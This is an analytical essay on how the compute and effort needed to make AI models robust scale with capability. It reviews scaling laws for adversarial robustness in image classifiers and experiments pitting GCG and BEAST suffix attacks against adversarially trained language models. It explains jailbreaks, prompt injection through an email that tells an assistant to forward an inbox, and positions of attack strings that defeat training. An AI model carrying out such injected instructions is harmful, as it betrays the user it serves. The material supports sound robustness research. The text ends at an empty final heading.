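# How the cost of making AI systems robust and safe has scaled with their capability: the measurements and what they show

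## What it would mean to measure the safety effort a capability requires

AI safety work aims to keep AI models from causing harm. Developers train language models, which are programs that answer written requests and increasingly carry out tasks, to refuse dangerous requests. They also pay experts to look for weaknesses, and they run software that screens what goes into a model and what comes out. This work takes money, time and computing power, and the amount needed may rise, stay level or fall as each generation of models handles harder tasks. A company has to guess which when it decides how many chips to set aside for safety research, and so does a government when it decides how much delay to ask of that company.

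For now, the safety effort a capability requires is a guess. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's model of rules for pacing AI development, points out that nobody has measured how much protection from catastrophe a given amount of safety research buys. Researchers have instead measured related quantities, namely how often attacks on models succeed, how long they take, and how much computation a defense uses. Relating those measurements to the cost of safety takes a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

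### The requirement curve

Capability here means how well a model performs tasks. Safety effort means whatever a developer spends to make a model safer, whether in computation, staff hours, running costs or lost performance. The requirement curve, written E(C, r), is the least safety effort that keeps risk at or below a level r when capability is C.

The definition includes a tolerable risk, r, because more effort usually reduces risk without eliminating it, so how much safety a model needs depends on how much risk someone chooses to tolerate. It refers to the least effort required because a developer's actual effort can be above the curve, as when half the safety budget is wasted, or below it, which leaves a risk greater than r.

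The closest published precursor is an essay by Cotton-Barratt (2024), *Safety Tax Functions*, which graphs the safety effort a technology needs against its capability. For "once-and-done" problems, the curve climbs until someone finds the solution and then goes flat. Error-correcting codes, for example, deal with noisy signals and take very little effort to apply once they exist. In computer security, the curve keeps climbing because every new layer of infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. Many problems mix the two, with one large problem to solve and then a smaller effort that never ends. Cotton-Barratt also draws a family of curves, one for each level of risk that people will tolerate, and E(C, r) expresses that family in symbols.

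### Elasticity, power laws and log-log plots

Elasticity puts a number on how steeply the curve climbs. It is the percentage change in required effort for a one percent change in capability. Suppose a developer needs 10 units of effort to keep a model at the chosen risk, and needs 40 units for a model twice as capable. Capability has doubled and required effort has quadrupled. Since 4 is 2 multiplied by itself, the elasticity is 2. In general, one divides the logarithm of the effort ratio by the logarithm of the capability ratio: log 4 / log 2 = 2. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below.)

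An elasticity can also be less than 1. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works through a case where research speed responds to computing power with an elasticity of one half. Quadrupling the computing power then only doubles the speed, and halving the computing power reduces the speed to about 71 percent of its original level.

A curve with the same elasticity everywhere is a power law, a relation of the form y = a x^b. For example, a square floor with sides twice as long needs four times as many tiles, and one with sides three times as long needs nine times as many, so the exponent b is 2. The constant a depends on the size of the tiles.

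Power laws are easiest to recognise on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On these axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is b and whose height depends on a. The slope is the number of factors of ten the line rises for each factor of ten it moves to the right, so a line that rises from 1 to 100 while moving from 1 to 10 has a slope of 2. If the plot shows required effort against capability, the slope is the elasticity.

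Here is how three requirement curves would look in data, all starting from the same place:

| Capability | Effort on a flat curve (elasticity 0) | Effort on a proportional curve (elasticity 1) | Effort on a faster-than-proportional curve (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 640 |

On log-log axes, the flat curve is a horizontal line, the proportional one rises at 45 degrees, and the last is steeper. The curve could also fall, which would mean a negative elasticity. Two measured points give only the average elasticity between them. Detecting a bend takes at least three points, and a problem that only had to be solved once would show such a bend when the solution arrived.

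If both axes count the same resource, such as dollars, the 45-degree line represents a constant ratio of safety spending to capability spending, which Cotton-Barratt calls a constant safety tax. On the "10% safety tax" line, a developer spends ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability. The starting allocation in Gan's model happens to lie on this line, with 50 percent of a company's computing power in capability research and 5 percent in safety research (the rest serves customers). If 10 percent were just enough today and the elasticity were 1, it would remain enough. If the elasticity were 2, each doubling of capability spending would double the necessary ratio, and after four doublings the developer would need to spend $1.60 on safety for every dollar spent on capability.

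### Where an elasticity could come from

A formal model helps to show what sets the slope. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe developers who race each other and divide their computing power between performance and safety. Each developer's safety is

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where X is the computing power spent on safety, p is the performance of the system, and A is a constant for how productive safety work is. The exponent α gives the response of safety to safety spending. The exponent θ gives the rate at which higher performance eats away at safety. Holding s fixed and solving for X shows that the required spending is proportional to p^(θ/α), so the elasticity of the requirement curve is θ/α. With α = 1/2 and θ = 1 it comes to 2, as in the invented example.

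The model represents the tolerated risk by s, the odds against a disaster. A 2 percent risk means odds of 49 to 1, and a 1 percent risk means 99 to 1. With α = 1/2, lowering the tolerated risk from 2 percent to 1 percent takes about four times the safety spending at every level of performance. This raises the whole line on a log-log plot without changing its slope.

The algebra does not require θ to be positive. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both safe and good at driving. Where only safe systems do well in the market, θ could be close to zero or even negative, and the requirement curve would be flat or falling.

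The slope also depends on how capability is measured, so an elasticity means little unless the measure is stated. In the same model, performance is a power law of computing power, with an exponent β. The safety requirement grows as the square of performance, so if β is 1/2, it grows in proportion to computing power. The elasticity is then 2 when capability is measured by performance and 1 when it is measured by computing power.

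These exponents are assumptions. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with computation than on how performance does, though they cite two studies that found power laws on some safety benchmarks. Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of economic growth and existential risk has much the same form. In it, the yearly danger rises as a power of total consumption and falls as a power of safety production, so holding the danger fixed also gives a power law for required safety. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the equation "a vast simplification" but allows that it may turn out roughly right. The same could fairly be said of the racing model, which, like Aschenbrenner's, shows what one would have to measure but doesn't provide the measurements.

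### The vocabulary of attack and defense

Most of the measurements come from people attacking models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around safeguards and make a system produce harmful content. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a whole range of refused requests.

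Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attack comes from the email rather than from the user.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attack succeeds, under a stated budget and a stated judge. If a locksmith tests a hundred front doors, spends up to ten minutes on each and opens seven, the success rate is 7 percent at ten minutes a door. It would probably be higher at an hour a door. It also depends on whether the judge counts a door that moved an inch as open.

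An attack's measured success rate also depends on which cases are counted. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) counted only examples that a model handled correctly before the attack. If a spam filter sorts 190 of 200 emails correctly and an attack makes it misjudge 19 of those 190, the success rate is 10 percent. The ten emails that the filter misjudged before the attack are excluded because those errors show a lack of ability rather than a lack of resistance to attack. In a separate test with harmful questions, the researchers used another language model to judge whether the model had answered or refused, because no simple rule can tell the two apart.

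Adversarial training is the standard way to use attacks for defense. The developer trains the model on attacked examples so that it learns to handle them. Howe and colleagues began each round by attacking the current model and adding 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data, saved a copy, and began the next round by attacking the updated model.

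Attackers and defenders both use computation, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as multiplying 3.5 by 1.2. Attack compute is the computation used to find attacks, and defense compute is the computation used to train or run defenses.

### Attacker cost, effort spent and effort required

Studies of AI models measure the effort an attack takes, the effort already spent on defense, or the effort required to keep risk below a set level. Only the last gives the requirement curve. For a home, the corresponding measures are how long a burglar needs to get through the front door, how much the homeowner has paid for locks, and how much the homeowner would have to pay to keep the chance of a break-in below one percent a year.

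Attacker effort is the most common measurement. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, gives the number of hours expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak. That number depends on both the attackers and the defenses in place at the time. The Institute thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer put into them, so a rise in attacker hours may reflect a larger safety budget, whether or not capability changed.

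Company accounts, staffing figures and promises show how much effort companies put into safety. Gan mentions that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the alignment of superintelligence over four years. Alignment here means getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to pursue the goals their developers intend. The pledge sets a budget but doesn't show whether 20 percent was too little, about right or several times too much.

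Some experiments measure how the effort an attack requires changes with the effort put into defense. Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2 percent success rate against the compute already used in adversarial training, on log-log axes, with a separate line for each model size. A slope of 1 means that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its compute to keep the same success rate. With a slope below 1, the attacker needs less than a doubling. This slope differs from the elasticity of the requirement curve because capability is on neither axis. Capability enters only when the lines for different model sizes are compared.

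To measure the required effort directly, an experimenter would add safety effort to a model in steps, estimate the risk after each step, and note the first step at which risk fell to r. Repeating this with a more capable model would give one elasticity. The scenario in Gan's paper on risk ceilings illustrates the kind of answer this would produce. Its most advanced model, without any protection, poses a monthly risk about 57 times the permitted ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power on safety, the company needs at least 17.2 months. If research were half as productive, it would need more than 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months the scenario allows for all of development. The inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements.

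The studies of real models mostly supply attacker cost and effort spent, and inferring the requirement curve from those is hard.

### What stands in for capability and for effort

Capability has no agreed unit, so researchers use proxies for it. Some use parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model that are set during training. Howe and colleagues, for example, compared models with about 8 million to about 14 billion parameters. Others use training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Others use scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, compared robustness to attack with scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions.

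Effort is also measured in several units: FLOP in experiments with automated attacks and adversarial training, hours in tests with human experts, and money in budgets. Lost performance counts too, because a safer model may answer fewer harmless questions or do worse on ordinary tasks. This loss is usually called the alignment tax, a term that also covers the extra cost that results from making the model safer.

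An elasticity has no unit. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies every effort figure by 60, which moves the line up on a log-log plot without changing its slope. A slope from a study that measures effort in hours can therefore be compared with one from a study that uses FLOP, although hours and FLOP may grow at different rates.

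## Image classifiers: the compute needed to match human robustness

The clearest attempt to extrapolate how much compute robustness requires comes from image classifiers, models that name the object in a picture. In 2024, researchers estimated that a classifier would need about 10^30 FLOP of training to resist attacks on a simple set of photographs as well as people do. But when they tested people on the same attacked photographs, they found that this target was partly ill-defined.

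### The task

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, each belonging to one of ten classes, such as horse, ship or truck. The best ordinary classifiers label more than 99 percent of them correctly. But an attacker who knows how a classifier works inside can usually make it fail by altering the pixels slightly, so that it labels a horse as a dog. Under the standard rule, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 percent of the range. Researchers chose a small limit so that a person would still see a horse and "dog" would be the wrong label.

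Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Researchers usually measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by the result. A stronger attack might fool the classifier on more images, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one.

The main defense is adversarial training, which Howe and colleagues also used on language models. For images, it takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. An ordinary training step runs an image forward through the network and then works backward to update the parameters, which together take about as much computation as three forward runs. An adversarial training step first searches for ten rounds for an alteration that fools the current network and then updates the network, which takes the equivalent of about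 27 forward runs in total.

### Two scaling laws

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network (from 36 million to 266 million parameters), the length of training, the number of attack rounds per image and the training formula, and they gave some classifiers a million extra synthetic images. They then sorted the runs into 19 groups by compute, took the most robust classifier in each, and fitted a power law:

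robust accuracy = 50.86 × FLOP^0.01

With an exponent that small, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would lift the paper's best classifier from 60.1 percent to about 61.5 percent. Taken literally, the scaling law implies that reaching 90 percent would require more than 10^17 times as much compute. That estimate could be off by many orders of magnitude because the published exponent has only one significant digit.

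The law was also based on runs that covered only two orders of magnitude of compute, and the researchers had no confidence intervals. When they followed a published recipe whose inventors had reported 63.58 percent, they got 59.92 percent and could not find out why. Other groups had already reached 71 percent, partly by using far more synthetic images. So the law describes the recipes that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, and better recipes could beat it.

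*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a best classifier with 73.71 percent robust accuracy, trained with roughly 30 times the compute of the largest run by Debenedetti and colleagues. Under the earlier scaling law, that much extra compute would have added only about two percentage points.

To find their own law, they trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of seven different qualities. They fitted the results with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

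L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, a measure of error that here combines performance on clean and attacked images. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, but E (unrelated to the E of the requirement curve) is an error that remains however large both become. With flawless synthetic images, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. A second fit turns loss into accuracy:

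robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Substituting L = 0.48 gives a ceiling of about 90 percent. The power law of Debenedetti and colleagues has no ceiling and would eventually pass 100 percent, so it cannot hold at very large scales.

The new law worked well within the range of the data. It indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size with the same compute. It was about one point more robust. They then set the record with a network of 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million samples, some of them repeats, using a little over 10^21 FLOP.

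The estimate of 10^30 FLOP is nearly nine orders of magnitude more compute than that run used. They calculated that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation. They concluded that the field needs better algorithms and network designs, because scaling up the existing ones won't match human robustness.

### When the attack fools people too

A ceiling of 90 percent could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some of the attacked images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best classifier misclassified under AutoAttack and showed them to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The three people named the right object in about 64 percent of the attacked images and did much better on the unaltered versions.

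The human level of 90 percent comes from this test. If people had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, as the classifier did, their average score over all 10,000 would be 90.46 percent. That assumption is generous, and three colleagues are a very small sample. The attacks were also designed to fool the classifier, so the figure doesn't measure how well people withstand attacks aimed at them.

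The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that too few of the four participants could identify the labelled object. In some of these, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition. In 39 percent of the invalid images, the object looked like a different animal or vehicle, and most participants gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. If the attack has made a picture of a horse look like a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is arguably right, but the benchmark counts that answer as an error.

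Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's score to 79.49 percent and the human score to 96.46 percent. This changes what a perfect score would mean, but the gap between the classifier and people remains about 17 points.

Human accuracy on attacked images may also fall as classifiers become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which attacks fooled people more easily when the network under attack had first been made robust. Noise that looks faint to a person can fool a fragile network, but fooling a robust one may require changing what the picture shows. If so, a human score measured on attacks against one classifier may be too high for attacks against a more robust one.

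Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe human vision differently in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They write that classifiers are still nowhere near as robust as people, or at least that the alterations that fool networks do not fool humans. That description fits fragile networks better than the robust one that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked. Salvatore and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions of variation there are among the images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For an ordinary network the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs of one class. Almost any picture is therefore close to one that the network would classify as a cat. For the most robust of the 18 networks they compared, the number fell to about 250, and a few of the images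 that the robust networks accepted had begun to look like recognisable animals. These results partly reconcile the two views, since robust networks share more of human perception than ordinary ones but are still far from matching it.

Earlier work cited in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, similarly criticizes AutoAttack for changing images so much that its attacks are easy to detect.

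### Results since 2024

Progress has been slow since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench that are tested under the 8-step rule, the newest from 2024. The most robust scores 75.28 percent, only 1.6 points above the result of Bartoldson and colleagues. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6 percent, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, so its robustness has meant somewhat lower accuracy as well as more compute.

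Even that small gain may not be real. The record holder uses MeanSparse, a component that developers add to a classifier after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse classifier at 44.78 percent under AutoAttack but only 42.25 percent under an attack adapted to it. The classifier it was built from scores 42.66 percent without MeanSparse, so the adapted attack erased the whole improvement. An adapted attack could also lower the CIFAR-10 record.

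The leaderboard's slow progress is consistent with the forecast but is weak evidence for it, since researchers may have turned to other problems. Testing the forecast would require a much larger training run. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, from 2025, reports that ten times more training data lowers attack success on image models by about 3.2 percent on average, and a model ten times larger lowers it by about 13.4 percent. These are also small returns to scale, but the study used different kinds of attack, including shapes laid over the image, so its figures can't confirm or correct the CIFAR-10 law.

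### How the requirement depends on the target

The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues also gives the compute needed for targets other than human performance. Halving the part of the loss that training can still remove takes about 18 times as many parameters (α = 0.24) and about 20 times as many images (β = 0.23). Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of about 365. Each further halving multiplies compute by the same factor.

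The table applies this to several targets, using the published parameters. The middle column assumes flawless synthetic images, as the 10^30 estimate does, and the last column assumes images as good as those from the study's best generator.

| Target robust accuracy | Compute with flawless images (FLOP) | Compute with the best generator's images (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 6 × 10^21 | about 10^25 |
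| 85% | about 3 × 10^24 | out of reach |
| 88% | about 10^28 | out of reach |
| 90% | out of reach | out of reach |

Raising robust accuracy from 80 to 85 percent multiplies the compute needed by about 450, and going from 85 to 88 percent multiplies it again by several thousand. With images from the best generator, the maximum accuracy falls to about 84 percent, so higher targets need better data, however much compute is available.

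These figures are uncertain near the ceiling. Rounding in the published parameters could alone shift the 88 percent entry by a factor of ten either way. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula, which gave a remaining error of 0.52 instead of 0.48. That would put the ceiling near 87 percent and make 88 percent unreachable. Even with the simpler formula, the human score of 90.46 percent is slightly above the 90 percent ceiling, so 10^30 FLOP would bring a classifier close to human level, at about 89 percent, but no amount of compute would be enough to match it.

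These numbers show how the effort on the requirement curve E(C, r) changes with the tolerated risk r. Because the task stays the same throughout, they give no elasticity with respect to capability. Reducing the error rate under attack to one in five would take a large but conceivable training run. The fitted law rules out reducing it to one in ten, partly because the attacks alter some images of horses so much that they no longer look like horses.

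## Attack compute against adversarial training in language models of different sizes

The CIFAR-10 studies varied the defender's compute and kept the attack fixed. For language models, Howe and colleagues varied the defender's compute, the attacker's compute and the size of the model. They found that doubling both sides' compute favors the attacker at every model size, but by less on larger models. If that pattern continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolation is much less well supported than the finding that attackers benefit more from the doubling.

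### Human attackers and three model sizes

Earlier evidence on model size comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 38,961 attempts by 324 paid crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say something harmful. The assistant came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four versions. The first was a plain language model, and the second was given a prompt full of examples of good behaviour. The third wrote 16 answers and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the scoring model's ratings as the reward.

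The RLHF version became harder to attack as it grew, and the other three showed no trend with size. But that result depends on the scoring model, which the RLHF version had been trained to score well on. When the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4, the trend disappeared. People also disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement among all the raters was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

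Howe and colleagues point out that three model sizes are too few to tell a trend from noise. Nobody held the attackers' effort constant either, and roughly 50 people produced about 80 percent of the attacks. Still, the RLHF result suggested that size might help only in combination with safety training, which is close to what the later experiments found.

### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, replaced the crowdworkers with programs. Most of their results come from Pythia, a family of ten language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also used Qwen2.5, a more capable family trained on trillions of tokens, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers that assign one of two labels, which left the Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion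 parameters.

Of the seven tasks, six are classification tasks. In the two everyday ones, the model decides whether an email is spam (Spam) or whether a film review is positive (IMDB). In two harder ones, it reads a pair of conversations and picks the one in which an assistant was more helpful (Helpful) or less harmful (Harmless). In the two artificial ones, it decides whether two passwords are the same (PasswordMatch) or which of two words is longer (WordLength). The seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether a chat model refuses harmful questions.

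Even tiny models can do most of the classification tasks, which makes it easier to compare robustness across model sizes. The smallest Pythia model sorts at least 98 percent of unattacked emails correctly, and the largest 99 percent. The comparison is harder on StrongREJECT, where the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only about 56 percent of the harmful questions before any attack, compared with 98 percent for the largest.

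This makes the Spam results easy to interpret, but it also limits what we can learn from them about capability. Parameter count serves as the proxy for capability here, and on this task the two have little relation. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest but is barely better at recognising spam.

All three attacks add a short string of text to the end of the input. The simplest tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses access to the model's internals to improve the string step by step. BEAST doesn't need that access and builds the string piece by piece, keeping the most promising candidates. GCG is the strongest of the three, and most of the results come from it. Howe and colleagues ran it separately on each example, which is a more powerful attack than searching for one string that works on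 many examples.

### Size without safety training

On IMDB, larger Pythia models are far more robust. GCG succeeds against the smallest on almost 100 percent of the reviews and against the largest on less than 20 percent. On Spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters is easier to attack than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size makes no visible difference. The percentages are not comparable between tasks, because GCG ran for ten steps on some tasks and two on others to keep the results away from 0 and 100 percent.

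The Qwen2.5 classifiers are just as inconsistent. Larger ones are somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly due to the training data. Larger models generated much of the text that all the Qwen2.5 models were trained on, and the small ones may have gained some robustness from it. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, 2024), a workshop version of the work, concludes more bluntly that without defenses, scale improves robustness little or not at all.

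Robustness rose steadily with size only on StrongREJECT. The chat models tested there had already gone through safety training, so the result fits the pattern Ganguli and colleagues saw with RLHF.

The attacker's side is much more regular. Success rises smoothly with attack compute, and the relationship is roughly a straight line if one plots the odds of success rather than the rate, on log-log axes. In symbols,

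ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attack compute, and a and b are constants for a given model and task. When ρ is small, the left side is almost equal to ρ, so success grows as a power law with exponent a. With a = 1, for example, doubling the compute would raise a success rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent. When ρ is close to 1, the failure rate shrinks by the same power.

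A lower a means that extra compute helps the attacker less. Under GCG, larger Pythia models generally have a lower a on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, while size makes little difference on the two artificial tasks. There are exceptions with other attacks, such as BEAST on Spam, where extra compute helps the attacker more against large models than against small ones.

Every step of an attack runs the model, so a larger model takes more compute to attack even if the attack succeeds after the same number of steps. To remove this effect, Howe and colleagues divide the attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model, meaning its initial training on general text. All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so both quantities grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Model size therefore cancels out, leaving roughly a count of attack steps.

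### The training loop

Adversarial training starts from the finished classifiers and proceeds in rounds. Each round consists of attacking the current model, adding the results to a pool, training on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples, and saving a copy of the model. The attack grows from 8 steps to 64 during training, because a robust model learns little from attacks that always fail.

Each round adds 200 attacked examples to the pool and trains on at most 800 of them. The first round therefore has 200 attacked examples among its 1,000, and every round from the fourth onwards has 800. Once the pool exceeds 800, the researchers favour recent attacks and ones that the model handles badly. Small models go through up to 60 rounds and the largest through 5, which keeps total compute similar across model sizes.

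The saved copies are then tested on 500 examples from a separate set, often with 128 attack steps, twice the maximum in training. Comparing the copies shows how robustness changed with each round of adversarial training.

### What the training bought

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of all sizes. Adversarial training also takes little compute compared with pretraining. On the Spam task, an attack using 0.0001 percent of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001 percent of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

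After adversarial training, the models' accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed level or improved, so there was almost no alignment tax in lost performance on these tasks. CIFAR-10 classifiers do lose accuracy on ordinary images when trained this way. One possible reason for the difference is that the text classifiers only have to resist a short string added in a known place, whereas the image attacks can change every pixel.

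Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness but more FLOP, which makes them more sample-efficient and less compute-efficient in the paper's terms. They may need fewer rounds partly because of the training schedule. The attack grows from 8 steps to 64 over the course of training, whether a model gets 5 rounds or 60, so by the fifth round a large model trains on 64-step attacks while a small one trains on attacks of about 13 steps. A fairer comparison would use the same number of attack steps for both in each round.

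Howe and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes large and small models more robust at similar rates. A large model that starts out more robust than a small one keeps its lead but doesn't extend it.

### Attacks the training did not include

A developer can't know in advance which attacks a model will face, so it matters whether robustness against one attack carries over to others. Robustness against the GCG attack carried over to the BEAST attack at every model size, and to a version of GCG with twice as many steps.

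Training only on random strings, a weak attack, was less useful. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, but large models gained much less. Howe and colleagues suspect that anything unusual at the end of a text can fool small models, so training on random strings is enough to help them. The larger models had presumably already learned to ignore such strings and needed harder examples.

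Model sizes differed most clearly when the attack string was moved. During training it was always at the end of the text. When the researchers inserted it 90 percent of the way through instead, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Among the Qwen2.5 models, even the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, handled the change on Spam, but it did not on Harmless, a much harder task.

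When the string came at the beginning of the text, the training didn't reliably help any of the models. This result comes from a single run because the test is expensive, but the failure is serious. Only the string's position had changed, and a real attacker can put text wherever the system accepts it.

### Attack compute plotted against defense compute

The log-log plot compares defense compute with attack compute. Each point is one saved copy of a model, and a line connects the copies of the same model. The horizontal axis shows defense compute, including the searches for attacked examples. The vertical axis shows the attack compute per example needed to reach a 2 percent success rate. Because attacks proceed in whole steps, Howe and colleagues interpolate between the last step below 2 percent and the first one above it.

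In the appendix plot for Pythia on Spam, the axes run from about 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP for adversarial training and from about 10^11 to 10^16 FLOP for an attack on one example. Howe and colleagues' main figure is a version of this plot that divides both quantities by pretraining compute. On that scale, adversarial training takes roughly 10^−4 to 10^−2 of pretraining compute and an attack takes roughly 10^−8 to 10^−6. For example, Pythia with 6.7 billion parameters needed about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to pretrain. A thousandth of that, about 10^19 FLOP, is a plausible amount for its adversarial training, and a ten-millionth, about 10^15 FLOP, is a plausible amount for one attack.

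The shares for Qwen2.5 are smaller, at about 10^−6 to 10^−4 of pretraining compute for defense and 10^−9 to 10^−7 for a GCG attack, mostly because these models were pretrained on at least 35 times as much text.

All the lines rise, so more adversarial training does force the attacker to use more compute. But every slope is below 1. If a slope were one half, for example, the attacker would only need to double its compute to keep the same 2 percent success rate when the defender quadrupled its own. The paper gives no fitted values for the slopes, so we can't tell whether they are closer to one half or to 0.9, a difference that would matter a lot over several orders of magnitude of compute. The slopes are even lower when the attack differs from the one used in training.

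Gleave (2024), who worked on the study, discussed earlier Pythia results in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* He said that the compute an attacker needed grew in proportion to adversarial training compute, which would be a slope of about 1. He still called the balance "very offense dominated" because the defender used orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. The later, larger set of experiments found a lower slope, which is less favourable to the defender.

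The results for model size are more favourable to defenders. The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so when adversarial training uses the same share of pretraining compute, attacking a larger model takes a larger share. Dividing both axes by a model's pretraining compute leaves the ratio of attack compute to defense compute unchanged, so the shift is not an artefact of the units. Howe and colleagues argue that this shift matters more in the long run than the slope of any single line. A developer who has reached the limits of adversarial training on one model could move to a larger model and start from a better line.

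On Spam, attacking one example typically takes a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute used for the whole defense. To reach parity, the lines would have to rise by three or four orders of magnitude relative to defense compute, and models spanning almost three orders of magnitude in size have not brought them close. Because the slope is low, each additional round of training also lowers the ratio of attack compute to defense compute, so the gain from a larger model has to outweigh that loss. The plot shows both effects, but not precisely enough to predict which would be larger at the scale of today's leading models.

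The results may also depend on the choice of defense. GCG uses a lot of compute to find training examples. Methods that search a model's internal representations instead of its text input use less, and Howe and colleagues think they could shift the slopes in the defender's favor. Developers of deployed chatbots also combine several defenses, such as separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and the experiments test none of these combinations.

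### One defense bill and many attack bills

The horizontal axis shows compute that the defender uses once, while the vertical axis shows compute that the attacker uses on every example. This explains much of the gap between them. The defender's compute covers attacks on 12,000 examples for a small model trained for 60 rounds, or 1,000 for a large model trained for 5, plus the training itself. The attacker's compute in the plot covers an attack on a single example.

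At a 2 percent success rate, however, an attacker has to try about 50 examples for each one that works. If the defense takes 10,000 times as much compute as an attack on one example, the attackers' total compute matches the defender's after 10,000 examples, or about 200 successes. A mail service facing millions of spam messages a day would pass that point quickly, and the attackers would then have used more compute than the defender.

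For an attacker who needs only one success, such as getting help with a weapon, the total doesn't matter, and the relevant compute is about 50 times the plotted amount. It may be more, because the 2 percent of examples on which the attack succeeds first are the easiest, and an attacker who wants the answer to one specific question can't swap it for an easier one.

Multiplying the attacker's compute by a fixed number of examples moves every line up without changing its slope. Training only once therefore helps the defender at any given level of compute, but doubling the compute on both sides still helps the attacker.

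The comparison is less favourable to the defender than this suggests, for two reasons. GCG had to start afresh on every example, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak, like the defender, would need to do the computation only once and could then share the result. The defender's training also has to be repeated for each new model, and a change as simple as moving the adversarial string to the front can call for more. Gleave adds that bigger models are more valuable to exploit, so attackers have reason to spend more on them. He thinks this roughly cancels the gain in robustness.

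### Pricing attacks on chat models

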